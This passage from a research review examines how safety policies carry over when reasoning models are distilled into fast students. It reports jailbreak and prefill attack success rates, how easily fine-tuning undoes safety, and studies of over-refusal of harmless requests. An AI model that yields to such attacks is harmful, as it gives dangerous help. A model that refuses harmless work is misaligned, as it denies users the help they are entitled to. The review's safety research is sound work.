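The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the models' reasoning short also increased refusals.

If the probe measures an intention to refuse, these models lose that intention at the last moment. But the probe was trained on two sets of examples that differed in topic as well as outcome, so it may partly measure whether the model recognises a harmful request. That would match the medical study, in which models registered a concern and answered anyway. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on eventual outcomes, so it could in principle predict from the start which chains will end in a drop. They also examined two of DeepSeek's distilled models, the kind in which Yin and colleagues found the drop. Hidden states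 for refused and answered prompts were far apart at the first thinking token, closer together in the middle of the chain, and far apart again at the end. A late drop may therefore be predictable from the beginning.

### Is no thinking safer?

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, varied how much models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 think under three conditions. In the first, they gave the model an empty thinking section, so that it had to answer at once. In the second, they filled that section with one ready-made sentence saying that the model could answer without thinking much. In the third, they made the model continue each time it ended its thinking, until it had continued ten times or written 10,000 thinking tokens. The table shows what percentage of responses to 250 jailbreak prompts a classifier judged unsafe.

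| Thinking | 7B student | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.4 | 51.2 | 32.8 |
| None | 10.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| One short sentence | 36.0 | 29.2 | 5.2 |
| Forced to continue | 48.0 | 48.0 | 26.4 |

Removing the thinking made every model much safer by this measure. On a second set of 310 openly harmful requests, the three models gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without thinking, compared with 45% to 64% with normal thinking. Forcing extra thinking also made them slightly safer, so the results don't show that each additional token makes a model less safe.

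The comparison exaggerates the benefit of not thinking, because the classifier judged the reasoning together with the answer. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two separately, 22% of responses to the openly harmful requests had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer, as did 8% of responses to the jailbreaks. A model with no reasoning can't fail this way, but this explains only part of the gap, because many of the answers were also unsafe.

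The more serious problem is that this comparison used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure over-refusal. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because turning thinking off made three of their four models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Training can cause extreme over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after being trained to refuse harmful requests immediately, without reasoning.

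Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, also found that DeepSeek's students were much safer with thinking turned off, and based a training method on this. They recorded which requests a safe model refused, which could be a reasoning model with thinking turned off, and trained a small classifier to imitate its decisions. They then trained the reasoning model so that its hidden states before the first thinking token predicted the classifier's output. They also fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason about the rest as usual. Against the PAIR jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 59.3% to zero for DeepSeek's 7B student and from 61.7% to zero for Qwen3-8B.

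Here the teacher can be a model that answers immediately and the student is a reasoning model, whereas makers of voice assistants want the reverse. Still, the result suggests that training can put a good deal of safety judgment into the hidden states that come before any written reasoning, where a fast model would need it. The classifier gives only a probability of refusal, so it can't be used to train a model to choose which parts of a dual-use question to answer.

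### Can models learn to deliberate?

Current models may fail to deliberate because their training never rewarded it properly, so deliberation could still be useful. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, compare safety with mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They looked for similar behaviour in four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, using 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too.

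They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR-1.5B, to explore and recover. On harmful prompts, reinforcement learning gave separate rewards to the two parts of the output:

reward for the reasoning = the smaller of its harmfulness score and 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − its harmfulness score

The model therefore received the highest reward when it reasoned about how it might comply and then answered safely. The cap of 0.3 removed any incentive to make the reasoning extremely harmful. On harmless prompts, the model was rewarded for being helpful.

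Kim and Kumar combined the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless requests answered into one score with a maximum of 1. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, while the same starting model trained only on the safety of its answers scored 0.892. A version that received both rewards as a single sum scored 0.910. SEAR-1.5B also gave safer answers when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text.

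The gain is modest, and Kim and Kumar tested the method only on a small model. But their result shows that changing how a model reasons can improve the balance between the two kinds of error. Ri and colleagues tested nine existing safety methods on four models, and none improved that balance on any of them. One method, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. However, Kim and Kumar compared reasoning models with one another, so their result doesn't show how much of its judgment SEAR-1.5B would keep if it had to answer without reasoning first.

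### What could a fast student lose?

Even at its best balanced accuracy of 88%, the probe gets 12% of verdicts wrong, and these errors could be concentrated in the hard cases. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 prompts are easy and 200 are hard. A probe that was right on 97% of the easy prompts and 52% of the hard ones would score 88% overall while practically guessing on the hard ones. Ri and colleagues report accuracy only for whole sets of prompts, so their figures can't rule this out. They also cite studies of ordinary reasoning problems in which probes could often read the answer to an easy question from the start but did much worse on harder questions. Some of the errors may also come from the probe itself, since a simple classifier can miss information that the model has.

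Ri and colleagues' prompts were already difficult. Most of the harmful ones were disguised, and the harmless ones were chosen because models tend to refuse them. If thinking helped much with disguised harmful requests or harmless ones that sound alarming, it should have improved at least one model on both measures, and it didn't. This weakens the case for caution about fast models on those two kinds of request, at least with teachers like these. The study didn't cover multi-turn conversations.

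It also recorded only whether a model refused or complied. When someone asks how thieves get past a bank's login codes, a model may decide immediately to answer and still use its reasoning to work out what to leave out. A fast student model could match its teacher's decision to answer but include a script that a thief could use.

The quality of the teacher also matters. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts, so most of its early decisions on them were wrong. A student loses little by skipping such a teacher's reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, but the model is fairly small, and a larger teacher might make better use of its reasoning.

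Finally, reasoning may matter in training even if it adds little when the model answers. Practice at reasoning about a policy could gradually shape the hidden state the model starts from, so that it needs the written steps less. Ri and colleagues leave open which stage of training creates the early signal. If reasoning does create it, a developer might need a deliberating teacher to train a fast student that answers well without deliberating.

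To find out what a particular student has lost, a developer could run the teacher with and without thinking, then test the student on the prompts where thinking improves the teacher's verdict. A developer would learn little from the student agreeing with the teacher on the other prompts, because thinking didn't help the teacher there.

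## Can fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs pass on the policy?

Answer-only distillation requires only the text of the teacher's answers, so it works even when the developer can't access the teacher's weights.

### What answer-only distillation aims at

Fine-tuning a student to reason minimises −log q(z | x) − log q(y | x, z), as in deliberative alignment. Answer-only distillation deletes the chain of thought z and trains only on the request x and the answer y, minimising

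−log q(y | x)

A developer can't get the same result by training a student with reasoning and switching the reasoning off later, because the student would only have practised answering after a chain of thought.

Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the answer-only loss is

H(p) + D_KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) )

The entropy, H(p), measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and the student can't change it. The divergence reaches zero only when q equals p, so the ideal student gives each answer as often as the teacher does, averaged over all the teacher's chains of thought. Those frequencies reflect how the teacher's reasoning affects its verdicts, so the ideal student reproduces that effect without writing out the reasoning.

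Suppose a teacher responds to the same request eight times, refusing six times and complying twice. A soft label keeps the split, while a majority label records only "refuse". If r is the student's probability of refusing, the two losses are

soft label: −0.75 log r − 0.25 log(1 − r), lowest at r = 0.75

majority label: −log r, lowest at r = 1

If the request is harmful, a student trained on the soft label complies one time in four, so someone who asks four times has a 68% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A student trained on the majority label always refuses. But if the request is harmless, the majority label turns a 75% chance of a needless refusal into a certainty. Majority voting therefore helps only where the teacher is usually right. On the harmful prompts in Ri and colleagues' tests, the majority label from Qwen3-8B would usually be to comply.

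Safe completions are harder to vote on because the wording of partial answers varies. A developer could use a model to pick the answer that agrees best with the others, but the result would depend on whether that model detected a single dangerous sentence.

### An early test outside safety

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2024) tested answer-only distillation on ordinary tasks. System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Llama-2-70B-chat was both teacher and student. As the teacher, it worked through intermediate steps, such as rephrasing the question or scoring a reply on several criteria. The team kept only the final answers, filtered them for consistency, and trained the model to produce them directly. The table shows accuracy in per cent, or agreement with human judges for the task of comparing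 replies.

| Task | Direct answer | With written steps | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia questions with biased information added | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

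The student beat its teacher on three of the five tasks, and it needed only 4 tokens instead of about 2,100 when comparing replies. Distillation didn't help on mathematics, where the student scored 7%. Mistakes in the labels can't explain that score, because about 57% of the 7,461 training answers were correct.

Yu and colleagues say only that mathematics requires a very different kind of reasoning. A likely explanation is that the other tasks use much the same procedure every time, which the student can learn as a single operation. Each mathematics problem needs its own sequence of steps, in which each step uses the result of the one before.

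Many safety decisions look more like the tasks where distillation worked. Applying a policy is similar to comparing a reply with a list of criteria, and ignoring a false pretext is similar to ignoring biased information. But recognizing that a user is gradually gathering what they need to impersonate their sister to her bank is more like the mathematics tasks, where distillation failed.

Where answers had a single correct form, the team sampled several and discarded the question if no answer won a majority. This helped with the last-letter task, where a student trained on unfiltered answers reached only 87.5%. The same filter would need care in a safety setting, because it would discard requests on which the teacher is split, and these are often the hard cases.

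### Why the right answers can teach the wrong rule

OpenAI argues that labels leave the rules behind them uncertain, and this is also the main objection to answer-only distillation. In a toy policy, only three yes/no features of a request could matter: whether the topic is dangerous, whether the user wants working steps, and whether the request is for fiction. The teacher refuses to give working steps on dangerous topics, even in fiction. The training data covers four of the eight possible combinations of these features.

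| Dangerous topic | Working steps | Fiction | Training label | Refuse dangerous steps | Refuse dangerous topics, except in fiction | Refuse dangerous steps, except in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | No | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
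| Yes | No | No | None | Answer | **Refuse** | Answer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Refuse | **Answer** | **Answer** |
| No | No | Yes | None | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Answer | Answer | Answer |

All three rules fit the training labels perfectly, and so do 13 stranger ones, because each of the four combinations missing from the training data could have either label. The bold entries are mistakes. A student that learns to refuse dangerous topics except in fiction will refuse a general question about burglary but write the locksmith story and describe every movement of the tools.

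One chain of thought could prevent this. If the teacher writes, "This asks for working steps on a dangerous topic, which the policy forbids however the request is framed", only one of the three rules still fits, even if the teacher chose its verdict before writing the reason.

One more answer, a refusal of the locksmith story, would also have picked out the correct rule from the three. So the objection is about whether the examples cover enough combinations of features. Three features give eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million, and nobody can collect an example of each. But the toy policy exaggerates the problem, because a pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about crime, fiction and harm, and so starts out more likely to learn some rules than others.

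### Refusals only a few tokens deep

Refusal training can also go wrong by mainly changing the first few tokens of a model's replies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that much of the difference between safety-trained chat models and their base models lay in those tokens. The base version of Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but with only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had safety training, but both had been trained on enough text to predict how a sentence like that usually continues.

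Fine-tuning can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of such openings and changing little else. To check for this, the team measured how far the safety-trained models' predictions diverged from the raw models' at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When the team wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the safety-trained models, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. The training was also easy to undo. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

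Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People don't write examples in which an assistant begins to explain how to build a bomb and then stops, so a model is never trained to stop partway. When the team added examples like that, the training affected later parts of the reply, and the models often resisted attacks better.

This concentration on early tokens matters for answer-only distillation because a bare refusal teaches the student little beyond its opening. The weakness is that the model can't recover from a bad start. Deciding early isn't itself a fault, since a fast model has to do so anyway. Training on safe completions should reduce the problem, because the difference between a good partial answer and a dangerous one often appears well into the text.

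*ShallowDefend* (2026), a later paper on attacks spread over several turns, builds on this finding. It keeps the safety training near the start of the output but replaces the refusal phrase with a written assessment and a decision that controls the rest of the response. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. Because the model has to write the assessment before it replies, it is no longer a fast model in the strict sense.

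### Do reasons help more than refusals?

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang and colleagues compared students trained to refuse without reasoning with students trained to reason before refusing. They fine-tuned the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models on GPT-4o's responses to 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
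|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretending to talk in code | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Request moved into the past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive pretexts | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Both kinds of student handled plain requests, but the students that had learned to reason did far better on every disguised attack, as we would expect from the toy policy. This experiment is a fairer test of learning from answers than Jin and colleagues' experiment, because the students trained on refusals also saw plenty of helpful answers.

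Training on more refusals didn't reliably make the student harder to jailbreak. When the training set grew from 800 to 5,000 harmful requests and from 2,500 to 30,000 harmless ones, the 8B student trained on refusals resisted past-tense requests better, but persuasive pretexts succeeded against it more often (92% of the time, up from 84%), and so did the jailbreak templates. With the same increase, the success rate of persuasive pretexts against the 8B reasoning student fell from 72% to 44%.

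The reasoning students could also use a rule they had not trained on. Many successful PAIR attacks invented a role or scenario, so the researchers added a guideline about such attacks to the prompt. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning student and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. Among the students trained on refusals, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell from 94% to 84% for the 70B one.

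Wang and colleagues' reasoning students still write out their reasoning when they answer, although the user doesn't see it. The experiment has no student that trains on the reasons and then answers without them, so it can't separate the benefit of training on reasons from the benefit of writing them out each time. A fast student would get only the first benefit.

*ThinkSafe* is also indirect evidence, because its students are reasoning models too. The team fine-tuned students on refusals with reasoning, then repeated the training with the reasoning removed from the refusals but left in the answers to harmless requests. The paper's safety score averages three harmful-response rates and an over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Removing the reasoning worsened the score from 29.5% to 44.4% for DeepSeek's 7B student and from 19.1% to 33.7% for its 8B student. For Qwen3-0.6B, the score improved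 slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

The results for the two larger students suggest that reasons matter, but the change also meant the models had to learn to think about harmless requests and refuse harmful ones immediately. The team suspects that switching between the two disrupted their reasoning. A fast student wouldn't have that problem because it never thinks first. The result for Qwen3-0.6B at least shows that a student doesn't always need the reasons.

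### Learning from reasons without writing them

A student can also learn to explain answers as a separate task. Hsieh and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2023, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. A large model wrote a rationale, a short explanation, for each training answer. A small model then learned two tasks from the same input, giving the answer and writing the rationale, with a tag to show which one was wanted:

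−log q(y | x, answer tag) − λ · log q(z | x, explanation tag)

The number λ sets how much the explanations count in training. The student never sees the explanation before it answers, so it has the same input when a developer uses only the answer tag. The explanations can still help because both tasks use the same weights. To predict a sentence such as "this asks for working steps", the model has to represent that feature of the request, and it can use the same representation when it answers.

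Hsieh and colleagues found that small models learned more from answers with rationales than from answers alone. They tested tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the result supports the method in general but doesn't show that it can pass on a safety policy.

Moderation models, which check other models' conversations for violations, come closer. DynaGuard, released in 2025, takes a policy written by the developer and can either give its verdict immediately or reason first. It was trained on both formats. Its job is easier than a fast assistant's because the policy is in the prompt and the output is only a verdict. An assistant has to write a partial answer that follows a policy it learned in training.

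### Teaching the reasons earlier

Models usually learn safety near the end of training, when they are fine-tuned into assistants. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught it earlier, between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They had the raw model write two kinds of text from about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless. One was a short document about each prompt with seven fixed headings, including the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. The other was a chain of thought with an answer. A larger model filtered both, and the researchers trained the raw model on the roughly 200 million tokens that remained.

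Average attack success fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4B model and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8B model, and general ability improved as well. Later fine-tuning did little damage to safety. Attacks on the 4B model succeeded 7.6% of the time after fine-tuning on general examples only, compared with 5.5% when half the examples concerned safety. For a model first trained on an earlier method's safety data, the same two kinds of fine-tuning gave rates of 17.3% and 7.7%.

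Zhao and colleagues also used the same chains of thought in two ways on the 4B model. The attack success rate was 22.8% when they served as ordinary fine-tuning data, no better than with the team's standard fine-tuning, but fell to 7.5% when they served as mid-training data. If this holds more widely, a failed attempt to fine-tune a student on reasoning doesn't show that the student can't learn from that reasoning.

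Models trained only on the chains of thought did about as well as models that also trained on the documents, so most of the benefit came from text in which the model reasons its way to an answer. The documents are of interest for fast models because they state reasons outside a reply, so a model could learn from them without ever writing a chain of thought.

The share of harmful prompts in the training data also mattered. Training on harmful prompts alone cut attack success to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and the model became less useful. Results were best when a quarter of the prompts were harmful. The main comparisons report attack success and general ability but not over-refusal, so they may miss some needless refusals.

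These students also learned to write their reasoning before they answer. Mid-training might be a good foundation for a fast model if a developer followed it with answer-only distillation, but the experiments don't include that combination.

### Learning to check answers

A model can give safe answers without being able to tell which answers are safe. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed DeepSeek's distilled models a request, an answer and a list of safety rules, and asked whether the answer was safe. Ordinary safety training made the models' own answers safer but didn't reliably improve their judgments. The 8B model became worse at judging answers as its own answers became safer, and the 7B model's judgments stayed close to chance.

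The team's method, SInternal, trains a model only on checking. The model writes eight responses to each request. For harmful requests that drew both safe and unsafe responses, the researchers keep one of each, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes an explanation of whether each answer breaks the rules. With S for the rules and c for the explanation and verdict, the model minimises

−log q(c | S, x, y)

Training on about 6,000 examples was enough to make the models' own answers safer, including against unfamiliar jailbreaks, even though none of the examples showed how to respond. It also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point than ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses did.

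Pairs like these would suit a student learning safe completions. For the question about login codes, one answer might include a usable script and the other might leave it out.

There are two reasons to doubt that the benefit would carry over to a fast model. First, the rules S stay in the prompt throughout training, so unlike context distillation, the method doesn't force the model to memorise them. Second, Zhang and colleagues observed that the trained models began to check safety spontaneously while reasoning. If the improvement comes from those written checks, a model that writes none will lose it.

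### Training on the student's own text

Text from another model can also damage a student's other abilities. *ThinkSafe* gives a mathematical account of why. Let p₀ be the student before training, α the share of its answers to a request that pass a safety filter, and p₀⁺ its distribution of answers restricted to those that pass. For any set of training answers r that all pass the filter,

D_KL( r ‖ p₀ ) = −log α + D_KL( r ‖ p₀⁺ )

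The term −log α is the minimum change the student must make to stop giving unsafe answers. The other term is zero if the student trains on its own passing answers and positive for any other distribution, so training on its own passing answers changes the student least.

A student that rarely refuses will produce few passing answers to harmful requests, so the researchers added an instruction to refuse, collected the student's answers and trained it on them without the instruction. When they instead trained Qwen3-1.7B on data from a DeepSeek student of similar size, its score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points. Keeping changes to the student small is one goal, but a better teacher is also useful because it handles some requests in ways the student wouldn't.

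Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that self-written data leaves a second mismatch. (The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training.) Fine-tuning gives every token in a fixed response equal weight, but when they compared a model with and without a safety instruction, the two disagreed mainly over the first ten tokens and over openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Their method, OPSA, lets the student write a response y and has a frozen copy of the same model, with a helpful instruction c in its prompt, supply the target for each next token:

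Σ D_KL( p₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ), summed over t

This is context distillation on the student's own text. The instruction encourages refusal for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The loss is close to zero where the student and teacher agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ.

The instruction has to make the teacher safer than the student. The team wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. The three they tested in training had rates from 9% to 78%, and those with higher rates produced safer students.

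The next table compares OPSA with *ThinkSafe* and with SafeChain's data, which came from a larger external teacher. Each cell gives the average harmful-response rate, then the average over-refusal rate, both as percentages.

| Student | SafeChain | *ThinkSafe* | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.7 / 2.5 | 19.0 / 14.8 | 15.4 / 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.5 / 1.3 | 13.8 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 8.1 | 1.9 / 6.2 |
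| DeepSeek 1.5B student | 51.1 / 2.6 | 42.0 / 13.9 | 32.3 / 6.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B student | 34.4 / 1.1 | 10.0 / 8.0 | 8.8 / 4.1 |

OPSA reduced both harmful responses and over-refusal on three of the five models, and on average it preserved reasoning ability better than *ThinkSafe*. On Qwen3-1.7B it reduced harmful responses but increased over-refusal, while on Qwen3-8B it slightly increased harmful responses and slightly reduced over-refusal. The external teacher did worst on harmful requests. It made Qwen3-8B less safe than before training, when the model gave harmful responses 27.3% of the time.

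The gains were clearest when an attacker wrote the opening of a harmful answer. Such attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against DeepSeek's 1.5B student after *ThinkSafe* and 3.6% after OPSA. They never succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models after OPSA. OPSA did worse than *ThinkSafe* against PAIR on three of the five models.

*ThinkSafe* reports less encouraging results from its own trial of on-policy self-distillation. On Qwen3-0.6B, the safety score was 28.9% (lower is better), hardly better than the 29.7% from *ThinkSafe*'s main method, and training took 37 hours instead of about three. The trial used a single refusal instruction and trained only a small set of added weights, while Fu and colleagues searched for a strong instruction and updated the whole model. The quality of the teacher's instruction may matter as much as the choice of training method.

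All these students are reasoning models too, but on-policy self-distillation doesn't require that. To make a fast student, a developer could put the policy and a finished chain of thought in the teacher's prompt and have the student answer without either. The original method, which Fu and colleagues adapted, similarly gave the teacher a verified solution to the problem. If the student began "Sure, here is the script", a teacher whose prompt contained reasoning that ended in a refusal would give more probability to next tokens that turned back towards refusing. The student would then get practice at recovering from a bad start, which ordinary refusals don't provide. It would still have to reach the verdict without written steps, so it could fail on requests that need several of them, as Yu and colleagues' student did at mathematics.

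## Can the reasoning be built into the weights?

Answer-only distillation trains only the student's output. A more ambitious approach also trains the student's internal computation, using the teacher's written steps or the hidden states those steps produce. If this works, the student reasons in its hidden states without writing any steps down, which is called internalised reasoning. Researchers developed the idea on arithmetic, and in 2026 one team applied it directly to safety.

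### Moving the steps into the layers

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to move reasoning from written tokens into a model's layers. A teacher model that writes out its steps produces a hidden state at every layer for every token. The team kept one state per layer, moving diagonally from the first layer at the start of the reasoning to the last layer near the end. They trained a separate model, the emulator, to predict these states from the question alone, and trained the student to answer from the predictions. GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, got 2% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right when trained only on answers, and 96% with the emulator.

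School mathematics was harder, with a score of 22%. One difficulty is that a problem can have several good lines of reasoning. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, a teacher model might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, which give different hidden states. An emulator that minimises squared error predicts the midpoint between them, which matches neither. The team therefore let the emulator choose among several candidate states. A student model trained on safety reasoning would face the same difficulty if its teacher sometimes reasoned towards a refusal and sometimes towards a partial answer.

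Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced all this with a simpler method. They began with a model that wrote out every step, then removed the steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, and kept training. With s of the m reasoning tokens gone, the loss is

−log q(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x)

For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 + 360. Once training has removed the 48, the model has to hold that number in its hidden states until it writes the answer. When s reaches m, only the answer loss −log q(y | x) remains, but the model's weights could already carry out the steps by then. Gradual removal matters, since the model did worse when the team removed tokens twice as fast. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

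| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Internalised steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| School mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| School mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Even a tiny model could absorb the fixed procedure of multiplication. School mathematics was harder, as it was for Yu and colleagues' student. Mistral recovered less than half of the gain from the written steps, and Phi-3 recovered almost none. Task size also matters. GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication, although it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed when it still wrote out some of them. The method used 808,000 examples for each multiplication task and 378,000 for school mathematics, and few safety datasets are nearly that large.

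### Thoughts without words

Coconut (2024) and CODI (2025) keep the sequence of steps but drop the words. After each step, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), Coconut gets there through a curriculum that gradually replaces written reasoning with these continuous thoughts. *CODI* (2025) uses a single stage, in which one model learns to write its reasoning as the teacher and to use continuous thoughts as the student. Its loss adds a term that pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's at one key token:

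loss = α · teacher loss + β · student loss + γ · difference between the hidden states

Both methods need more than one pass to answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) explains that the model processes a preset number of continuous thoughts before it answers. Each thought takes about as long as a written token, so the model saves time by using fewer thoughts than it would tokens. At 100 tokens a second, ten thoughts would take a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a voice assistant. But developers can't read the thoughts as text, so they lose a way to check what the model is doing.

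These methods are at an early stage. The experiments in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used models of up to 4 billion parameters. Training also becomes unstable as the number of continuous thoughts grows, because the thoughts collapse into nearly identical states. A newer method, SIM-CoT, counters this by adding a decoder during training that ties each thought to a particular written step.

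### What safety reasoning changes inside a model

*More Thinking, Less Talking* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents the most direct attempt to internalise safety reasoning, a method called Hierarchical Internalization of Adversarially-Guided Reasoning (HIAR). HIAR was designed mainly for secrecy rather than speed, because a written chain of thought can leak harmful details and show attackers how the model decides. But a model that does its safety reasoning in one pass would also be fast.

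The researchers first looked for where in the model the reasoning has its effect. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They used causal tracing, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. The results suggested that safety reasoning turns a harmful answer into a safe one mainly in the feed-forward parts.

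Next, they compared the hidden states for a request on its own, H, with the states for the same request followed by safety reasoning. The difference is

ΔH = H(request and reasoning) − H(request alone)

with one column for each example. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so these differences could in principle point in thousands of independent directions. In fact, ten directions accounted for over 96% of their variance. Safety reasoning evidently moves the model in much the same few ways, whatever the request.

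### From reasoning to a weight update

If the reasoning always has a similar effect, a fixed change to the weights might reproduce it. Let W₁ be the first matrix in a feed-forward part. With the reasoning in the prompt, the matrix produces

W₁(H + ΔH) = W₁H + W₁ΔH

Without the reasoning, but with a change ΔW to the weights, it produces

(W₁ + ΔW)H = W₁H + ΔW·H

The two are equal if ΔW·H = W₁ΔH. With many examples no ΔW may satisfy this exactly, and the best fit (the smallest, if there are several) is

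ΔW = W₁ · ΔH · H⁺

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that don't have one. The rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in it, can't exceed the rank of ΔH. This makes the update cheap to store. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, but an update of rank ten needs only 80,000 numbers. HIAR stores its updates with LoRA, a standard technique that leaves the original weights alone and adds a product of two thin matrices.

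A toy model with two-number hidden states shows how this works. The first number rises with how alarming a request sounds, and the second with how far the model already leans towards refusing. Two harmful requests give the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), and safety reasoning adds 1 to the second number of each. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix,

H = (1, 1; 0, 1)

ΔH = (0, 0; 1, 1)

W₁ = (1, 2; 0, 3)

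H has an ordinary inverse here, so H⁺ = (1, −1; 0, 1), and

ΔW = W₁ · ΔH · H⁺ = (2, 2; 3, 3) · (1, −1; 0, 1) = (2, 0; 3, 0)

The new matrix, W₁ + ΔW = (3, 2; 3, 3), maps the first request's state (1, 0) to (3, 3). The old matrix gives the same result for (1, 1), the state the model would have reached by reasoning. The new matrix also gives the correct result, (5, 6), for the second request. The model now behaves on both requests as if it had read the reasoning.

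Suppose, though, that the photographer's question about shooting a newborn gives the state (0.8, 0). Proper reasoning would find it harmless and leave the state alone. The update adds (1.6, 2.4) to the output anyway, which is four-fifths of the push towards refusal that the first harmful request gets. To prevent such side effects, HIAR's calculation includes harmless examples, on which the update should do nothing. It minimises

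‖ΔW·H_harmful − W₁ΔH_harmful‖² + μ‖ΔW·H_harmless‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where μ sets how much the harmless examples count and λ keeps the update small. In the toy model, adding the photographer's question with μ = 1 and λ close to zero cuts the push on it from 80% of full strength to 49%. It also cuts the push on the first harmful request to 61%, because the two states point in the same direction and the update can't treat them differently. With thousands of dimensions, an update has far more room to separate requests, but only where the hidden states already register the difference between them.

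Separate theoretical work supports the idea that text in the prompt can act like a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) proved that, in a simple transformer block, a context has the same effect as a rank-one update to the feed-forward weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extended the proof to newer designs such as Google's Gemma. But the exact update depends on the context and the token, so it has to be recalculated whenever either changes. HIAR needs a single update that works for every request, including requests nobody has written reasoning for.

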